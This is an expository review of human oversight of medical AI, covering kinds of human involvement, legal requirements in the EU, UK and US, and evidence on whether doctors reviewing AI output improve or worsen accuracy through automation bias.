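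A final arbiter is closest to the person in an endpoint action. The sepsis doctor is a final arbiter if she can reject the antibiotics and order something else. If she can only accept or reject, Chiodo and colleagues would say that she is monitoring. That seems too harsh for medicine. Their definition of a real query leaves out stopping the program, so a veto alone never counts as changing the result. But a patient who gets no antibiotics has been treated differently from one who does, and may die as a result. If stopping counted as a result, the veto would be an endpoint action. Chiodo and colleagues also call the power to stop a crucial safety role. A doctor with only a veto is better described as having the final say on whether the software's plan goes ahead, without being able to order an alternative.

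Involved interaction gives the person the most influence, but it doesn't guarantee the final say either. The doctor using the sepsis software is the arbiter only if the exchange ends with her choice. If the software asked her ten questions and then ordered whatever it worked out from her answers, she would have influenced the decision but not made it.

An arrangement can also turn into a weaker one without anyone redesigning it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave banks scores that predicted whether applicants would repay a loan, and the banks decided whether to lend. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice treated the scoring itself as such a decision, because the banks relied on it so heavily. In their own terms rather than the court's, Chiodo and colleagues read this as an endpoint action that had weakened into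 monitoring. If a clerk approves every score above a threshold and refuses every score below it, her judgement *f* is a rule that a program could apply without her. Although the line between using a score and merely passing it on is vague, the court could still tell that these banks relied on the score too much.

Chiodo and colleagues think that involved interaction would have prevented the slip. For example, the software could have asked the bank whether an applicant's postcode should affect the score. This would help if the staff thought about each question. But a clerk who accepts scores by habit can answer such questions by habit too, and they would then add to her work without giving her more influence.

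### Failures of each arrangement

Each arrangement tends to fail in its own way. Chiodo and colleagues divide failures into those of the machine, the workflow, the interface between person and machine, the person, and outside circumstances such as bad laws. They drew these categories from one author's ethics consultations with more than 25 AI start-ups, then compared them with the literature. They worked out which failures go with which arrangement by reasoning rather than by counting, but their cases are instructive.

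Monitoring mostly fails because the person gets tired, slips into automation bias or lacks the courage to stop the machine. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in the first recorded accident of this kind. The employee at the wheel had had nothing to do for 19 minutes and was looking down, though Uber expected her to keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot just above the brake for the whole journey. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but kept misclassifying her, and it gave its first warning with 0.2 seconds to go, which is roughly a human reaction time. The crash began as a machine failure, and because of the workflow nobody could correct it. The employee was held liable, and the company was not.

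An endpoint action puts all the risk on one moment, so it fails when the person has too little information or time, or makes a biased judgement that nobody checks. The alarm system at Notre-Dame in Paris detected the fire of April 2019 and sent the monitoring office a message with the word "fire" but not the exact location. The employee on duty, who was on his third day in the job, had to send a guard to check because French fire alarms don't call the fire brigade automatically. The guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then phoned his manager instead of the fire brigade, couldn't reach him, and had to wait for him to call back and redirect the guard. More than half an hour passed before anyone called the brigade. Chiodo and colleagues count the employee's lack of power among the failures, along with poor training and the incomplete message.

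Involved interaction gives a person more chances to catch mistakes, but also to make them. Long exchanges are tiring, and small biases can add up over many answers. Frequent interactions can also seem more influential than they are. Chiodo and colleagues note that the program's questions reveal something of what it is doing, which makes the result easier to explain. But every answer changes the next question, and every question affects how the person thinks, so if the patient is harmed, it may be impossible to say which step was to blame. They call this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable. It is less serious than that suggests for a final arbiter who makes a clear decision at the end, because she can answer for that decision even if nobody can reconstruct how the earlier exchange influenced her.

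### Six conditions, and a reviewer who fails most of them

In 2018, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who found that being in the loop is weak evidence of control, proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. Both apply to the whole system of software, people and institutions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. For example, if a dying patient says that she wants comfort and no further treatment, the plan should change because she said it. The tracing condition requires that the system's behaviour can be traced back to at least one person, among those who designed it or use it, who understands what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for those effects.

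Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises conditions that apply more directly to hospitals, which Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen proposed in 2026. For a clinician's judgement to protect patients, she needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs and authority to challenge its recommendations, and she must be able to intervene in practice. The three want hospitals to secure these conditions from the purchase of a system until its retirement, rather than depend on individual vigilance.

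A hypothetical doctor covers several wards at night. The sepsis software sends her 40 recommendations per shift, and she gives each about two seconds. Nobody has trained her to use it. Hospital policy allows her to reject any recommendation, and the "reject" button works. Tonight the software recommends antibiotics for an old man who told the evening nurse that he wants only to be kept comfortable. The nurse wrote this in a note that the software doesn't read, and the doctor accepts the recommendation.

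The night doctor lacks the knowledge she needs, since she doesn't know that the software ignores nurses' notes, and she lacks the time. She has formal authority to reject recommendations, but she would have less in practice if she had to phone a consultant in the middle of the night for every rejection. Whether she is able to intervene depends on how much intervention the hospital expects. She can reject one recommendation, but *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, says that the people who oversee a high-risk system must have the authority and technical means to adapt it or switch it off. A night doctor can't adapt the system or switch it off, and most hospitals wouldn't want her to.

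The system fails the tracing condition's counterpart, the tracking condition, because the old man gave a decisive reason and it made no difference. It might still satisfy the tracing condition if, for example, a senior physician tested the software, knows that it doesn't read notes and accepts responsibility for using it anyway. The system's behaviour would then trace back to the physician, and the night doctor would play no part in meeting the condition. If there is no such physician, the system fails the tracing condition too. The night doctor knows that people will blame her but doesn't understand the software, so she meets only half of the condition and could easily become a moral crumple zone.

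Now suppose the hospital trains her and cuts the recommendations to five per night, with ten minutes for each. She now meets all four conditions for clinicians, but these conditions only give her the opportunity to exercise judgement. She may still accept everything because she is afraid of the consultant or wants to get back to bed. Sterz and colleagues, whose 2024 account of oversight Chiodo and colleagues cite, therefore also require the overseer to have intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight and the self-control to act on her own judgement. Even a conscientious reviewer may miss some harms. Abulibdeh argues that oversight built around a single neutral reviewer misses harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, and ten more minutes with one chart wouldn't reveal them.

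## Which human the laws, guidelines and research name

Once a hospital has decided what its reviewer is for, it still has to choose one, and it might expect the law to specify who that should be. Seven texts matter most for medicine. Two are EU laws, the AI Act of 2024 and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which since 2018 has limited the decisions that software may make about people from their personal data. The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU and then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. In the United States, a federal statute of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device, and California's SB 1120 has restricted health insurers' use of AI since January 2025. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* and the World Health Organization's *Ethics and Governance of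 Artificial Intelligence for Health*, both from 2021, are not binding.

In the table, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use somebody's data. In health care, this is usually the hospital.

| Text | Who the human is | Who picks that person | Power over the output | What the affected person can demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Anyone with the necessary competence, training and authority | The deployer | Disregard or override it, or stop the system | Notice and an explanation, but only for listed uses |
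| GDPR, Article 22 | Anyone acting for the controller | The controller | Enough to change the decision | No solely automated decision, with exceptions; under two of these, a human to contest it with |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Anyone whose involvement is "meaningful" | The controller | Undefined, but ministers may define it | After a solely automated decision: information, a hearing, human intervention, a chance to contest |
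| US device exemption | A health care professional | Nobody; the developer states the intended user | Review the basis of a recommendation independently | Nothing |
| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue | The insurer | Sole power to deny, delay or modify care as medically unnecessary | Independent medical review, under older state law |
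| UNESCO | Humans, including the public | Left to member states | Final decision on diagnosis and treatment | Reasons, and review by a designated member of staff |
| WHO | Clinicians and patients | Left open | Override | Ways to question a decision and get redress |

Only the two American rules require the human to belong to a profession. The affected person does not choose the human under any of the seven.

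### The EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, the provider builds the means of oversight and the deployer supplies the person. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that natural persons (human beings, not companies) can oversee them effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) says those persons must be able to know what the system is and isn't good at, guard against their own automation bias, read an output correctly, set it aside or replace it, and switch the system off. The paper adds that somebody must be able to override the system, but the article doesn't require anyone to be present. A nurse who watches a screen and can halt the sepsis software might therefore satisfy the article as well as a doctor who signs each order. Providers must enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate" (quoted in *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026), so they may offer less where the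 risk is lower.

*Article 26*, the European Commission's May 2026 copy of the deployer's duties, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but leaves it free to organise its own staff and resources. A hospital could appoint a consultant, a pharmacist or an engineer in another building, or split the job so that one person reviews recommendations and another can switch the system off. Lawmakers were more specific about remote biometric identification, in which software recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities, but there is no comparable requirement for a diagnosis.

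Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that lawmakers have given the duties to the right party. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which is apparently the first cognitive bias that EU law has mentioned by name. But the bias also depends on the overseer's motivation and on how her organisation works, and the provider controls neither. The manufacturer can put a warning on the screen of the night doctor with 40 recommendations per shift, but the hospital draws up her rota. The hospital's duty to give her "support" may well extend to a lighter workload, though the Act doesn't say so. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce. Proving that bias misled an overseer requires knowing what an unbiased overseer would have decided, which is impossible for many decisions.

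Under the EU AI Act, what a patient can demand depends on how the system is classified. A system may be high-risk because it is part of a product covered by EU safety law, as much diagnostic software is, or because its use appears in Annex III, a list of uses that affect fundamental rights. The list includes emergency triage but not treatment recommendations on a ward. Deployers' duty to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system applies only to listed uses, as does the right to an explanation in Article 86. A patient whom software ranks in the emergency department could therefore ask what part it played, but the Act would not give her that right when other software recommends antibiotics for her on the ward. Neither provision entitles her to speak to the person overseeing the system.

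These duties don't apply yet. The AI Omnibus, the first substantive amendment to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in medical devices, the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL gives the new date as 2 August 2028, a year later than before. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* concludes that until late 2027 only contracts will settle whether the human fallback is real, if anything does. A hospital buying the sepsis software, for example, can require that its staff be able to override and stop it. The conclusion is too pessimistic about decisions made from personal data, though, which the GDPR already covers.

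### Data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing of their data and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them, but it doesn't oblige anyone to appoint an overseer. The law firm Mills & Reeve, in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), explains that there are exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must be able to contest the decision with a human being. The rules are stricter for health data, which software may use to decide alone only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The human who hears the objection acts for the controller, so a patient who contests a hospital's automated decision reaches an employee of the same hospital.

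Much depends on the word "solely", because almost any organisation can have a person formally approve an automated decision. In the SCHUFA case, a rejected loan applicant had asked the credit agency for the data behind the score. SCHUFA explained in outline how it calculated scores but kept the weight of each factor secret, and argued that its clients took the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the scoring itself counts as an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on the score, even if a clerk at the bank formally grants or refuses the loan. Without such a rule, the applicant would be left without an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells risk scores to hospitals, if the staff follow them as closely as a bank follows a credit score.

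In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority enforced the rule by fining Uber €824,990,000, which the law firm Mills & Reeve put at almost 2% of the company's 2025 turnover. *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, says that between 2018 and 2022 Uber used software to deactivate drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings. The authority found no meaningful human involvement in these decisions, which could cost drivers their income. The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France, and Uber has appealed. Article 22 doesn't contain the word "meaningful", but European regulators have read it into "solely" since guidelines issued in 2018, which count a reviewer only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision.

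Since February 2026, a UK act has classed a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone. The act doesn't otherwise define "meaningful", but a minister can declare, with Parliament's approval, that a certain arrangement does or doesn't qualify. The same act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. The night doctor, who has a working "reject" button and two seconds per patient, would pass the intelligence services' test but might well fail the one that applies to hospitals.

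The critical question in *Meaningful human involvement*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is whether the reviewer can really influence the decision before it is applied, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the draft that the ICO published in March 2026 adds that reviewers should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic and limitations. It also says that designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because a designer finishes work before there is any decision to influence. This is stricter than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which a designer can satisfy. The draft may still change, since the ICO described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming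 in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising from November.

The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), on automated decision-making, includes the example of a hospital that uses an algorithm to sort incoming patients by urgency. If no human is meaningfully involved, the triage is a solely automated decision. Because it relies on symptoms and medical histories, the special restriction on health data would also apply, and the hospital would need either explicit consent, which an unconscious patient can't give, or a legal basis of substantial public interest. Without that legal basis, someone such as a triage nurse has to make the decision with the software's help.

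The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement during a decision from human intervention, which the affected person can request afterwards. The law provides for intervention only when the decision is solely automated. Oddly, these articles therefore give a patient the right to a second reviewer, also supplied by the hospital, only if the first reviewer's involvement was too slight to count.

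The legal charity Public Law Project objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the reform would abolish an existing right for every decision that doesn't use specially protected data. The objection is mostly fair. British lenders and employers have gained more freedom to automate significant decisions, provided they offer the safeguards. Patients have lost less, because health data remain specially protected.

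### American rules that name a profession

Under the federal exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software isn't regulated as a medical device if it meets several conditions. It must not analyse medical images, which excludes most of the software that radiologists use. It must advise a health care professional, let her independently review the basis of its recommendations, and not be intended as the main thing she relies on. Congress treated her ability to review as a reason for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) not to regulate the software, but the exemption doesn't require hospitals to have a professional review anything. Because the test concerns the software's intended use, a developer can meet it through design and labelling even if hurried doctors accept every recommendation.

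Patients don't qualify as reviewers. The FDA treats software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment to patients or their caregivers as a device, however clearly it explains the recommendation. In its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the agency also used to classify software as a device if it gave the professional a single recommendation, because people are more prone to automation bias when they see one answer than a list. Since January 2026, the FDA has said that it won't enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Sepsis software that sounds an alarm probably remains a device, because the agency gave it as an example in 2022, reasoning that people who must act quickly are unlikely to have time to weigh other information.

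SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, is the most specific of the seven texts about who the human is and what they must consider. When a Californian health insurer assesses whether a treatment is medically necessary, software may not deny, delay or modify it. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do so. This reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The prohibition covers refusals, delays and changes, so an insurer can plausibly let software approve requests by itself. This makes sense if the human is there to protect patients from wrongly losing care.

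The insurer still picks and pays the physician. A patient who disagrees with her can use independent medical review, an older Californian procedure in which outside doctors whom neither side chose reconsider the refusal. Those doctors are the final arbiters in the cases that reach them, and their finding binds the insurer.

### UNESCO and the WHO

In a 2021 recommendation, UNESCO's member states agreed that humans should always take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, but they didn't say which humans. The recommendation extends oversight beyond individuals to "inclusive public oversight". It also allows states to attribute responsibility to legal entities as well as to people, so a hospital or a company could be held responsible. It is more specific about who reviews a decision afterwards. Someone whose rights are affected should be able to learn the reasons and make their case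 to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision.

The WHO comes closest to including patients. Its first principle, protecting human autonomy, means that humans should stay in full control of health care systems and medical decisions, and that AI should help providers and patients make informed decisions. Clinicians should be able to override a system. The WHO also recommends a "human warranty", under which clinicians and patients evaluate a system while developers are building it and after hospitals start to use it. These recommendations don't settle what a hospital should do when the doctor accepts the software's recommendation and the patient doesn't, though medical law usually does, since a competent adult can refuse treatment.

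### Whom researchers put in control

The academic literature is no more exact. Hille and colleagues searched five databases for publications up to September 2021 that combined the phrase "meaningful human control" with a word for health, medicine or clinics. They found 583 records and kept 39 after removing duplicates, texts they couldn't obtain or read, and those that mentioned health only as an example. They also checked 84 AI ethics guidelines from an earlier review by Anna Jobin and colleagues, and kept three. In these 42 records they marked 168 passages on meaningful human control and coded each under nine headings, including who makes control possible, who exercises it and who checks it.

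Under "who exercises it", they coded clinicians in 25 passages, patients in five and designers in four, though a single long paper can account for several passages. Under each heading, at least 103 of the 168 passages specified nothing, so most passages about human control in health care didn't identify the human.

The sampled publications mostly mentioned patients alongside clinicians and linked patients' control largely to being informed. For instance, before consenting to robotic surgery, a patient might need to know when the surgeon can override the robot. One publication described a larger role for patients, as "comanagers" of their data and of the processes that use it.

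The ratio of 25 to five shows little more than what a small, young literature emphasized. The search missed work that used only terms such as "human oversight" or "human in the loop". It also ended before the release of ChatGPT, which patients could ask for medical advice, and before the EU adopted the AI Act.

Hille and colleagues propose dividing control into three strands. Enabling control means creating the conditions for it, a task that falls mostly to designers in the literature, and less often to lawmakers and researchers. Exercising (or "enacting") control means acting on the system or monitoring it. Evaluating control means finding out whether anyone actually had it. Hardly any passages specify who should do this, though government authorities are mentioned twice. On the sepsis ward, the manufacturer could enable control by showing which data led to a recommendation, and the hospital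 could do so by giving doctors enough time to read them. The doctor would exercise control. A safety committee might then evaluate it by checking how often doctors reject recommendations and what happens to those patients. If the rejections stop at three in the morning, the committee might tell the hospital to change the rota.

This scheme improves on asking for "a human" because it allows three answers, which can differ, to the question of who is in control. Hille and colleagues also want patients and relatives to be considered for a larger role, but they leave that question open. The strands can't identify the final arbiter, because the scheme has no rule for deciding between a doctor and a patient who both exercise control and want different things.

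In *Outgrowing the infancy?* (2023), a blog post about the review, the three warn of "MHC-washing", which, like greenwashing, means labelling a product "meaningful human control" without considering what that requires or changing anything in practice. They also warn in the review that using a system may be irresponsible even where the control is real. Suppose a hospital lets software rank dying patients for intensive care by their likely cost. The ranking could be indefensible even if the people reviewing it had all the time, training and authority they needed. Conversely, one of the six critical passages that Hille and colleagues found (59 were favourable) argued that doctors may have to give up control in some emergencies because a robot acting alone would do the patient more good.

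In most later work, the clinician is still in charge. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a 2024 synthesis of qualitative studies, found that every group wanted humans to retain control. Researchers and clinicians thought clinicians should be free to override the software, and when its finding differed from a human's, both clinicians and patients preferred the human judgement. One patient wanted AI to be a tool for the dermatologist, not a replacement. This is good evidence that patients rank the dermatologist above the software, but it doesn't show whom they would put first if they themselves disagreed with the dermatologist.

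*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) defends the clinician as the final decision-maker on philosophical grounds, drawing on selected literature instead of a systematic search. It follows the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino, who thought that clinical judgement has to answer three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. AI can help with the first two. The third takes practical wisdom, because somebody has to fit the medical facts to the patient's values and circumstances, and the paper gives this task to the clinician in conversation with the patient. Yet if the answer depends on the patient's values, the patient has at least as good a claim to give it, so the argument supports giving a human the final say more strongly than it supports giving it to the clinician.

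*Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (2026) argues that control over medical AI suffers when others unduly limit what patients and clinicians can contribute. Giving someone a job title doesn't solve this problem. The old man had told the nurse he wanted only comfort, and she had written it down. Appointing either of them as the human in the loop would have achieved little if everyone had kept ignoring her note.

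Places with few doctors may have nobody to appoint. Kabata and Thaldar's *Human in the loop requirement and AI healthcare applications in low-resource settings* describes a fourth model alongside the usual three. In this model, the human is out of the loop because people lack the expertise to intervene or can't respond in time. California can reserve decisions for licensed professionals because it has plenty of them. Where the nearest physician is a day's journey away, a similar rule for diagnosis would deny patients the software's help and still leave them without a physician.

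## Whether a human final say makes decisions better

If a hospital has a physician who can make the final decision, whether she reduces errors depends on how often the software is right, how often she corrects its errors, and how often she replaces its correct outputs with wrong ones.

### The break-even rule

Let *a* be the share of cases in which the software is right. When it is wrong, the reviewer replaces its output with the right answer in a share *c* of cases. When it is right, she replaces its output with a wrong answer in a share *s*. Her final say adds (1 − *a*)*c* correct decisions and removes *as*, so it raises accuracy only if

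(1 − *a*)*c* > *as*, or equivalently *c* > *s* × *a*/(1 − *a*).

Suppose the sepsis software makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. The doctor corrects 4 of the 10 errors and wrongly reverses 6 of the 90 correct recommendations. That leaves 90 + 4 − 6 = 88 right, two fewer than if nobody had reviewed them. She caught 40% of the errors and left 93% of the correct recommendations alone, so she isn't careless. But when the software is 90% accurate, review helps only if the share of errors she corrects (*c*) is more than nine times the share of correct recommendations she reverses (*s*), and here it is only six times as large.

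At 99% accuracy, *c* has to exceed 99*s*, so a doctor who wrongly reverses 1% of the correct recommendations would have to correct more than 99% of the errors. More accurate software is harder to improve on because it leaves the reviewer fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to reverse by mistake.

The rule counts every mistake equally, which hospitals may not want to do. If each of the doctor's four corrections prevents twice as much harm as one of her wrong reversals causes, the four together offset eight wrong reversals, and her review does more good than harm even though it lowers accuracy. Also, *c* includes only errors she puts right. If she notices that the software has recommended the wrong drug but orders another wrong one, the patient is no better off.

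A reviewer who always ignored the software would be just as accurate as she is working alone. To do better than both herself and the software, she has to follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, so she needs some way to tell when it is wrong.

The comparison here is with software that acts alone. Many researchers instead compare the reviewer with doctors who have no software. If those doctors would have got 80 of the 100 cases right, the reviewer's 88 is much better than their result and slightly worse than the software's. People who disagree about whether "AI plus doctor" works are often making different comparisons.

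### People and software together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) made both in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of the systems were older than today's generative AI. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which comes close to testing a human final say. The participants included doctors, students and people doing small paid tasks online.

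To compare such different tasks, they measured each difference in standard deviations, relative to how much individual scores vary. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). The second comparison is slightly too demanding, because picking the better of two measured scores tends to pick one that was raised by luck. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

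In one experiment in the set that shows this, researchers gave people the same kind of AI help on different tasks, using systems that were right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone, barely better than chance, and 69% with AI. When classifying images of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI.

These figures limit what *c* and *s* can be. To get from 73 correct answers on the bird images to 90, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors. With the hotel reviews, they must have spoiled at least 4 of its 73 correct answers, and more if they also corrected some errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement. They didn't test this, but it fits what the break-even rule requires of a reviewer. Telling people how confident the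 AI was, or explaining its output, made no significant difference on average.

Generative AI hasn't changed the overall pattern so far. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find experiments with generative systems and extract their data. By 26 October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). The researchers audited only 30 papers at each stage, and they warn that the agents may have missed studies or misread figures. Still, the results agree with those of the 2024 analysis, which included hardly any of these studies.

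Studies of doctors are fewer and much less precise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for comparisons of clinicians working with and without language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. They found ten peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025, only two of which could be pooled on accuracy. Clinicians with AI were right 1.59 times as often, but the confidence interval, 0.08 to 32.74, is too wide to show whether AI helped or hurt. In two other pooled comparisons, AI raised scores for diagnosis and management by 4.88 percentage points (0.65 to 9.12), but a new study's result would probably fall anywhere from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. AI improved the quality of clinical documents, but 26% to 36% contained factual errors or similar problems, depending on the study and how it counted them. In studies that also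 tested the AI alone, clinicians with AI didn't always outperform it.

The best-known trial in this field is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In November and December 2023, 50 American physicians worked through up to six written cases. Half the physicians could use GPT-4, and half had only their usual reference sources. Experts scored their reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

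The physicians therefore had access to a model that diagnosed better than they did, but gained almost nothing from it. Goh and colleagues suggest that some asked it poor questions, while others stuck to their first impression and dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial didn't measure why. Training and practice might help a lot if the main reason was poor questions, but not much if it was dismissal. The physicians also chose what to ask, so their situation differs somewhat from that of a doctor who must accept or reject a finished recommendation.

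In a JAMA essay of August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, having people correct its errors will probably make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises their evidence, which includes the 2024 meta-analysis and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. They also cite a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists on 302 of those cases.

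Emanuel and his co-authors are right about the direction of the effect, since a higher *a* makes the break-even rule harder to satisfy. But a team that does no better than AI alone has not made care worse. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, and that a few recent studies found physicians alone did as well as AI or better. Two of the four also have a commercial interest. One is chief executive of the medical AI company Curai Health, and the other has invested in Curai Health and OpenAI.

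### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias lowers *c*, because the reviewer lets some of the software's errors through. Researchers measure this by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had made the suggestions up, so the results don't depend on any particular model. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to win the radiologists' trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

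| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is *c*, and *s* is 100% minus the middle column. The suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 mammograms. Applied to all 40, these shares give about 25 correct ratings for the inexperienced radiologists, 26 for the moderately experienced and between 28 and 29 for the very experienced. Only the very experienced did at least as well as the suggestions, and only barely better. If the suggestions had been right 36 times out of 40 and the very experienced radiologists had behaved in the same way, they would have got about 31 right, five fewer than by accepting every suggestion.

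That last step is uncertain, since people may trust a better system more and overrule it less often. Sánchez also points out that nobody's health depended on the ratings, and that real systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40. The experiment shows that even experts follow wrong advice, but it doesn't measure how often they do so in ordinary work.

Training doesn't prevent automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors saw the original recommendations, and half saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Mean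 scores for diagnostic reasoning were 84.9% in the group with the original recommendations and 73.3% in the group with the altered ones. The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

The second group had wrong advice in only half its cases. If it did as well as the first group on the other half, its doctors must have named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with planted errors, which would be a much better *c* than the radiologists had. But the doctors with sound advice still got 9.5% of diagnoses wrong. With an *s* of 9.5%, a *c* of 62% improves on the AI alone only if the AI is right less than about 87% of the time. The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so the course may have helped without being sufficient. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none.

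*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made a correct decision about ten times as likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy below what participants achieved without any. The review adds that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same bad advice harmed doctors' decisions about as much when they believed it came from a human expert as when they believed it came from AI.

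An AI system can also mislead by missing something. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Researchers had chosen the set to include many AI errors. For the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study is small, but it points to a weakness in the argument from error, which assumes that using the AI doesn't change a reviewer's own ability. Here the missing prompts seem to have made readers worse at finding the cancers that the AI had missed. A hospital can't estimate *c* by testing its doctors without the software.

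Warnings can raise *c* somewhat. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians saw how well ChatGPT had done on standard tests, together with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (1.4 to 13.9). Three other language models produced the ratings, so part of the improvement came from models checking ChatGPT rather than from better human judgement. That hardly matters for patients, but it weakens the case for relying on the physician alone.

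### Screening real patients

The largest trial of AI in use had much more favourable results. In the Swedish MASAI trial, 105,915 women had mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is usual in Sweden, or with the help of AI. Recruitment ran from April 2021 to December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The AI, Transpara 1.7, scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

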